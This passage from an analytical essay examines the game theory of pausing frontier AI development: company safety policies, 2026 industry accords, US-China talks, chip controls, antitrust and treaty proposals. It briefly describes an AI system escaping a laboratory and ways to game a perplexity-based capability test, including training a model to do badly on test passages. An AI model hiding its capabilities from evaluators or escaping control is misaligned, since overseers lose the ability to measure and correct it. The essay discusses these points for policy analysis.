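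The timing supports the critics. Anthropic introduced the precautions for its third safety level in May 2025. Anthropic (2026), which explains the new policy, describes their costs as reasonable, yet in May 2025 the company also narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It dropped the unilateral promise before reaching the higher levels, which might have required security that a RAND report called "currently not possible". Its assessment of the policy's successes mentions better safeguards but no occasion when the policy made it stop training. Backward induction would lead one to expect a company to keep a promise while doing so is manageable and to change it before keeping it becomes very difficult.

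Besides the expense, Anthropic said it changed its pledge because governments had done less than it hoped and the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory trials ended, more powerful models were available. This ambiguity weakened its case for asking other developers to act.

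Game theory also gives some support to replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one. In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning, if B believes that A will pause whatever B does, B gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing, so it races. If B believes instead that A will pause only if B does, B gets 3 by pausing and 1 by racing, so it pauses. A would still need a reason to keep its word, since it could get 4 by racing once B had paused. In the trust game, A would get only 2 by doing that, so it would keep its word willingly.

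But the conditions in the companies' policies are mostly about lowering safeguards. The conditional strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games reward restraint as well as responding to defection. Under Anthropic's 2025 footnote and OpenAI's clause, the company may lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival but isn't obliged to raise them in response to a careful one. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to check the effect on overall risk would limit this, though the company would do that check itself.

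Anthropic's 2026 policy comes closer to what the theory recommends, because an appendix commits the company to delaying development if necessary in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
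- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument about their own models, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk before going ahead.

The second commitment is a real conditional promise, but it applies only if every relevant competitor meets the condition. If there were four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all four would do so is about 41%. Anthropic would also judge the evidence itself, and it admits that it will often have too little information to know whether the condition has been met.

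The promise also does not settle who goes first. Two developers with the same policy could both be careful, or each could wait for the other and both remain careless. These are the two equilibria of the trust game, and a third party would probably have to coordinate the move from one to the other. Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is especially dangerous in models of AI races. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but a rival could not rely on that.

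In February 2026, Anthropic abandoned a promise it had presented as central to its policy, as its critics say, but it is right that pausing alone might have achieved little. Its decision is consistent with both the critics' explanation and its own, so a better test is how companies behave when their rivals also offer restraint.

### From calls for a slowdown to an accord

Such offers became more common during 2026. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories could not commit their employers to a slowdown, but they were in effect asking for a way to make one practical.

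ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had all publicly called for AI development to slow down. Each could have slowed his own company's work at once, but their proposals depended on the other companies and, to some extent, on government regulation.

One of these proposals quickly drew a matching promise. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He did not make this conditional on what rivals did. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. Accepting monitoring without promising restraint requires a company to give up much less than a pause would. But evaluators inside both companies might later verify a slowdown that neither would undertake on trust.

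ABC News also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, but that OpenAI would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Delaying the money from a share sale could be a costly signal of the kind discussed earlier, but it is hard to interpret because companies also postpone share sales for ordinary financial reasons.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. It contained four commitments but set no dates and stated no penalty. The dates came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

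| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls on safety |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance |

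Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for having no way to monitor what companies did. The new terms improve on them in one respect, since outsiders should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the year. They will learn less about what the auditor does, and the final item commits a company only to aim for a meeting. Stan noted that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

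None of the listed terms requires a company to slow down. If all six companies met every deadline, that would show they can keep modest public promises with deadlines, but it would be weak evidence that they would keep a promise that let a competitor overtake them.

### Limits that outsiders could check

In November, two proposals went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. It would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

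If a company produced a much stronger model every 120 days and could do no useful work on the next one while it waited, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and slow progress by a third. A 90-day wait would slow it by about 43%. The effect would be smaller if people or older models could continue part of the work. Amodei opposes a general pause, and this proposal is closer to a speed limit. In September he had argued that slowing down from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

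Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed instead that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

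To calculate perplexity, take a passage of *n* words and record the probability that the model gave to each correct word before seeing it. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is

(1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For two words with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, or 4. This means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would be a minimum perplexity that no model could go below without approved safeguards. This limit is attractive because one number summarises a model's general ability to predict text, and an inspector with access to the model could calculate it the same way for every developer.

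Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. This training can make a model better at writing software or doing research without making it better at predicting text.

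A developer could game the measure by mixing each prediction with random noise, so that the correct word gets about half its previous probability. In the example, perplexity would double from 4 to 8, and the model would look much weaker. But the model would still rank the possible words in the same order, and the developer could remove the noise after the test. An inspector who controlled the model during testing could prevent this. It would be harder to detect a model deliberately trained to do badly on test passages.

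The flaw matters because an agreement without an outside enforcer depends on the parties detecting each other's breaches. In the earlier repeated game, where secret cheating yielded 5 a month instead of 4, the pause held if δᵏ was at least 0.5, where δ is the monthly discount factor and *k* is the number of months before punishment. If δ is 0.95 and rivals detect cheating after three months, δᵏ is 0.86 and the companies would keep the pause. If false test results hide the cheating for two years, δᵏ falls to 0.29 and the same companies would break it.

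The companies have had trouble defining capability even for their own use. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. In July 2026, the company revised the threshold to exclude cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors cancel out the speedup. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One of OpenAI's tests for critical self-improvement is whether a model has cut the time between generations to a fifth of its 2024 level for several months. By the time a model met that test, the company would already have had months of very fast progress. OpenAI therefore added an earlier warning sign, a research agent better than any human scientist, but people could disagree about when such an agent existed.

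Outsiders can check chips, electricity use and dates more easily than a model's capabilities, though these are less direct measures of danger. A waiting period is somewhat easier to verify, because evaluators inside a company could check the company's records for when a new model began working on its successor. They would still have to decide whether that model was "much stronger" than the last. An agreement might therefore combine a rough physical limit, which a rival can verify, with capability tests run by evaluators inside the company.

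The choice of measure also affects how the parties divide the gains. A perplexity limit would constrain a developer whose strength is predicting text more than one that is better at reinforcement learning. Each developer therefore has a reason to favour the measure that constrains it least, and even a sound technical objection may serve the interests of the developer raising it.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

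American antitrust law makes it risky to turn these proposals into an agreement. When competitors jointly hold back a product, their customers get less of it or pay more. Felstead warned that judges might therefore condemn a joint delay of new models without considering the reasons for it.

Safety might not be a good antitrust defence even if judges considered it. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Court held that antitrust law allows no defence based on the claim that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers who said that competition was making them careless would be making a similar claim.

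Antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals but allows them to behave similarly without one, so a developer may slow down by itself, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. But "we will stop if you do" sounds like an offer, and a rival's public reply could sound like acceptance. On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on roughly this theory. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

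A lawsuit is only an allegation, and public statements about policy may be lawful. Still, successful private plaintiffs in antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing may discourage companies from making firmer commitments. Vaguer statements carry less legal risk, but they give rivals less to rely on.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right, because only some measures require companies to agree. OpenAI can admit outside evaluators without consulting anyone, but competitors would have to agree on a common limit to the rate of progress.

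Regulators could offer guidance instead of an antitrust exemption. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on the subject opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One argument against an exemption is that it suspends a law that protects customers. Companies that met to discuss safety could also discuss prices or agree on standards that newcomers could not meet. Regulators could use guidance to identify exchanges they consider harmless, such as warnings about a newly discovered flaw, while leaving the law in force.

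Guidance would not bind the courts, however, so it could not have prevented the subscribers from suing. It also could not make a pause enforceable. Guidance may be enough for talks about safety methods, but companies that wanted a firm limit on development would be much safer if Congress imposed one.

### Regulatory capture and the problem of motives

When companies ask for legislation, critics suspect them of wanting protection from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means regulation that serves established companies at the public's expense.

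There are good reasons to take the charge seriously. Large companies can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones can. A rule that slows every developer may also preserve the current ranking, which benefits the leader. For this reason, a joint pause in Roussel and colleagues' model was more attractive to the leader than to the laggard.

A defender of the plan can reply that it applies to frontier developers, so the companies calling for it would be among the first whose training the government could block. Anthropic's policy also recommends trying to spare smaller developers "unnecessary compliance burden". The rules would do very little to protect established companies if they applied only to models more capable than any that newcomers can build, but Sacks's charge becomes stronger if they also cover less capable models.

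Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September call, but they also lead established companies, so their support doesn't show that the call was free of self-interest. Selfish motives wouldn't prove that the plan was bad, though. Some chemical companies expected to profit from substitutes for ozone-depleting substances, and the Montreal Protocol still worked.

Outsiders can't observe these motives. A company that sincerely feared its own models might publish much the same proposals as one that wanted the government to protect its lead. The difference would show if a company had to choose between keeping its lead and accepting a rule it had called necessary. None of the 2026 proposals had forced a company to make that choice by early December.

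There are also too few companies to support a general rule. The three that wrote frameworks with clauses about rivals did not write them independently. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its 2025 framework followed Anthropic's and Meta's, and Google DeepMind cites policies by OpenAI and Anthropic. The similar clauses may show how one idea spread rather than how any company would behave under competitive pressure. Anthropic's unilateral promise to pause lasted 29 months, during which no court or regulator could penalise the company for changing it. Its end is fair evidence about promises of that kind, but no leading developer has yet made a promise to pause that someone else could enforce.

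## How governments have bargained over AI so far

A pause binding companies in more than one country would need government backing, above all from the United States and China. By early December 2026 the two had opened a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious accidents, but neither had accepted a binding limit on the AI it could build.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023 the US and Chinese governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces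 New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* offers a reason for this difference: China saw the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts that the Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

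Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart dialogue, and in September they announced the new dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

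The two accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, match less well. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that AI must always remain under human control, but mentioned no agreement about military decisions. Short official reports leave many things out, so the omission does not mean Bessent was wrong. Still, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by late November how the understanding would work.

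| Date | Step | What kind of step it was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Talks |
| Late 2024 | Presidents affirm human control over nuclear use | Statement of principle |
| May 2026 | Presidents agree to start a new dialogue | Agreement to talk |
| September 2026 | Governments announce the dialogue and an incident channel | Working arrangement with no announced penalty |
| November 2026 | Bessent reports an understanding on military AI | Statement of principle, described by one side |

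The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. Suppose an AI system escapes from a Chinese laboratory and disrupts American power stations. Washington might mistake the accident for an attack, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But a government that had attacked would also call it an accident, so the channel will help much more if the caller can hand over evidence, such as the system's logs. During a pause in AI development, the channel could also keep a false alarm from ending the agreement, though it would not deter a government that had decided to cheat.

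### What each side says it wants

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the governments to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

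Xi Jinping has called for China and the United States to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and to prevent the misuse of AI together, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. His government also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue running alongside it, a spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The choice of forum is itself a bargaining issue because it could affect how much support China has. Asia Times reported in 2026 that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. If those countries took its side, China would have more support at the United Nations than in talks with the United States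 alone.

The two sides also disagree about who needs the talks more. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks if China were leading the race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times claimed that Washington had asked for an AI summit because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Each side would get better terms by seeming to need the talks less, so both statements are weak evidence of who needs them more.

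Neither government has publicly offered the other a pause, so their statements don't show whether a bargaining range for one exists, but they do show overlapping interests in preventing accidents and misuse. A speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said that long-running unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. A self-enforcing agreement needs only mutual interest, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

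Some Chinese experts favor small steps. One quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers joint exercises, exchanges on safety testing and talks about terminology. Terminology matters because two governments cannot cap frontier models until they agree on what a frontier model is. Before the September meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the US and China to work on that definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

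### Do chip controls make a deal easier?

The United States restricts the AI chips that China may buy. In November 2026, the best chip available under licence was Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's most advanced. Chinese developers had partly avoided the restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. A new rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

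In bargaining terms, the controls worsen China's disagreement point. Some evidence suggests that they have a real effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely. In the compute example, making the race worthless to B cut B's share of a deal from 0.4 to 0.35 and raised the total gain from agreeing.

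The controls also give the United States something to trade. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* judged that Beijing used the May summit partly to forestall new tariffs and export controls, which suggests it would make concessions to avoid them. Controls could also make a pause easier to police. Gan finds that slowing the follower's own research increases the time it needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped, and so lengthens the response window.

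If Washington lifted its chip controls in exchange for a pause, China could collect more chips during the pause and would need less time to break out. The concession China most wants might therefore weaken the agreement most. Negotiators could reduce the problem by allowing only chips in inspected data centres that serve customers, but those chips would be worth less to China.

There is also evidence that controls make a deal harder, because permission to buy a chip gives little leverage if the other side no longer wants it. Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own chip industry. Asia Times likewise described a Chinese consensus that more curbs would push firms towards self-sufficiency.

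How much this matters depends on how soon China can replace what it has lost. Take the compute example again, and let the shares be yearly. With the controls in force, B gets nothing by racing and would get 0.35 a year from a deal today. Suppose that after *n* years its own chips restore its disagreement payoff to 0.1, so that it could then get a deal worth 0.4. If it can't reopen a deal once it has signed, B does better by waiting when

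0.4δⁿ > 0.35

and so when δⁿ is more than 0.875. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, B waits if its own chips will be ready within about two and a half years, and signs now if they will take longer. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". If Chinese leaders agreed with him, the controls would give them a reason to settle soon. If they expected to catch up quickly, the same controls would give them a reason to hold out, and Washington would have to make its offer before its leverage disappeared.

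China can also retaliate. It restricted exports of rare earths, which many industries need, in response to American tariffs, and Wu reported that in September 2026 the United States was still working to restore supplies. That dispute began with tariffs, not chips, but it shows that a country that uses controls to worsen a rival's position may provoke retaliation that worsens its own.

Neither the US nor China has announced a deal that trades chips for restraint in AI development. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the disputes that the November meeting left unresolved. The controls may have helped persuade China to negotiate, but China also has other reasons to do so, and it had held talks with the previous US administration. There is stronger evidence that the controls slow Chinese developers than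 that they bring an AI agreement closer.

Whether the controls can work as leverage depends largely on why Washington wants them. An official who values China's weakness for its own sake will demand major concessions before lifting them, and Bessent's remarks about the American lead suggest this view. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that Washington would lift the controls if China showed restraint. The new rule's timing does not make that easier to believe, although a negotiator might also tighten controls just before a meeting to have more to concede later.

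### Agreeing to negotiate without agreeing to be bound

At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

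This was probably the most that the reluctant governments would accept. A state that opposes binding rules loses little by joining talks that might not produce any, and joining lets it help write the text rather than leave that to others.

The next stage is harder to interpret because the legal question remains open. Fearon's argument implies that governments bargain seriously over terms they expect to enforce and may concede a great deal over terms they don't. If the experts quickly produce a strict text, governments may have found common ground, or some may just expect the text never to bind them. A long dispute over definitions might be the better sign, since governments have little reason to fight over words that will have no effect.

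The decision is also weak evidence about a pause in AI development. The rules would limit how armed forces use AI, and a country could obey them while training ever more capable models. But the 13 years give an idea of how slowly a large conference moves, and a pause negotiated at that speed would come only after several more generations of models.

### Three proposals

Outside government, researchers have written much more ambitious plans. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China would promise each other in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would halt development in 2035, once AI had matched the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. Both would make their research transparent and train models only in audited data centres. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty that would halt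 development much earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can deter one another from seeking dominance through AI without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that tries.

| | Plan A | Draft treaty | Threatened sabotage |
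|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | No AI beyond the level of top human experts until 2040 | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and limits on research | No bid for dominance through AI, with no numerical cap |
| **Who checks** | Inspectors, who count chips and audit data centres | The members' own inspectorate, with help from intelligence agencies | Mainly spies |
| **Penalty** | The other side restarts its own work, in Gan's test of the plan | Pressure that can rise to sabotage or force | Cyberattacks, and if necessary strikes on data centres |
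| **Answer to a breakout** | Discover it before the cheat catches up | Stop so early that a cheat has far to go | Disable the project |

Plan A lets both sides use very capable AI during the pause, so they give up less by joining. But a side that cheated would start close to superintelligence, with a large stock of chips. In Gan's model, the pause would need cheaper monitoring, a freeze on new chips or some penalty for cheating besides racing to last the full five years.

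The draft treaty's limit is about a twentieth of the computing power that outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. By Parshall's figures, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unregistered would need more than two and a half years to reach the limit, so cheating on a small scale would be slow. But companies would have to stop training anything close to the models they sell today. In terms of the repeated game, the treaty lengthens the response window but makes joint restraint worth less to governments that doubt the danger. The design therefore works better for governments that already fear superintelligence.

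Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal requires the least from governments in advance. They argue that states can already spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If it works, every state gains less from racing for dominance, which should make governments more willing to negotiate. They would strengthen the standoff by making clear how each side would escalate, building data centres away from cities and eventually adding inspections.

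### When to carry out a threat of sabotage

Critics doubt that such a threat would be credible. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether the proposal would produce a stable balance. A state would have to carry out a threat to sabotage an AI project before the disaster, based on a guess about what the project would become, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice.

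A government may struggle to decide when to sabotage a rival's project, as well as to find the will to do it. Suppose government A would lose 20 if government B gained dominance, and would lose 2 from B's retaliation if A sabotaged B's project. The expected benefit of sabotage is 20 times the chance that the project would otherwise succeed, times the chance that sabotage would stop it.

| Stage of B's project | Chance it would succeed | Chance sabotage stops it | Expected benefit of sabotage |
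|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Middle | 25% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Late | 40% | 20% | 1.6 |

A would carry out the threat only in the middle stage. Early on, the danger is too uncertain to justify a confrontation. Later, B may have copied its model to many places or be using it to defend itself. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to hide when the middle stage begins and to get through it quickly. If A fears missing that stage, it has a reason to strike too soon.

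The proposal's defenders have two good replies. The first is that the original plan starts with covert cyberattacks, which should provoke less retaliation than bombing. If retaliation reduced A's payoff by only 0.5, sabotage would be worthwhile at all three stages in the table. The second is that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines, as Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They added that AI systems taking over AI research would be the most useful warning sign. A government only has to think an attack likely enough to make its project a bad investment.

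That warning sign is hard to identify because automation arrives gradually. Anthropic has had trouble defining the same threshold for its own models, even with full access to them, and a foreign intelligence agency would know much less. Deterrence also requires both rewarding restraint and punishing defiance, but if A can sabotage B at little risk, it may do so for ordinary commercial reasons even when B holds back. The proposal is therefore most convincing as a way to discourage an open, rapid push for dominance, and least convincing against a hidden project or a slow advance.

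### What surveys say about risk and restraint

In polls cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superintelligence until they could show it was safe and controllable. One of the polls came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. In 2023, about 60% backed the institute's call for a six-month pause, and 43% in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned AI might cause human extinction.

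In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. The median estimate for extinction alone is usually about 5%.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the researchers' estimates relate to the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and public fear relates to *C*, the harm from losing control compared with the value of winning. The table uses the same settings as before and shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for two equal states to each keep a joint pause.

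| Chance of catastrophe from racing | A state keeps a joint pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 |
| 10% | 2.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 |
| 31% | 0.54 |

The range of expert opinion is wide enough to change which game governments are playing for any *C* between 0.54 and 2.93. The range only roughly fits the question, because the researchers were estimating how AI will turn out overall, not how much more dangerous it would be if governments raced. The 31% figure also includes outcomes that are merely bad.

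None of the answers above measures *p*, the chance a government assigns to its rival keeping a pause. Someone can want superintelligence delayed and still want their own country to continue developing it if China does. A more useful poll would ask Americans whether they would keep a pause if they thought there was a one-in-four chance that China was cheating, and ask Chinese citizens the same about the United States.

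Even a well-designed poll would be weak evidence of what states will do. Respondents give up nothing by supporting a pause, and few of them vote on that issue alone. People with more influence have also said one thing and done another. Elon Musk was one of more than 30,000 people who signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and he announced a new AI company, xAI, about four months later. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that year putting the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies went on to build more powerful models. These signatories may well have meant what they signed, since a developer in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game can fear the race and still take part.

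Officials' opinions should be the best guide to how states will behave, but officials mostly give them in speeches, where they are also bargaining. An anonymous survey of the people who would advise on an agreement could reduce this problem, though their views might change after a crisis, an election or a rival's breakthrough.
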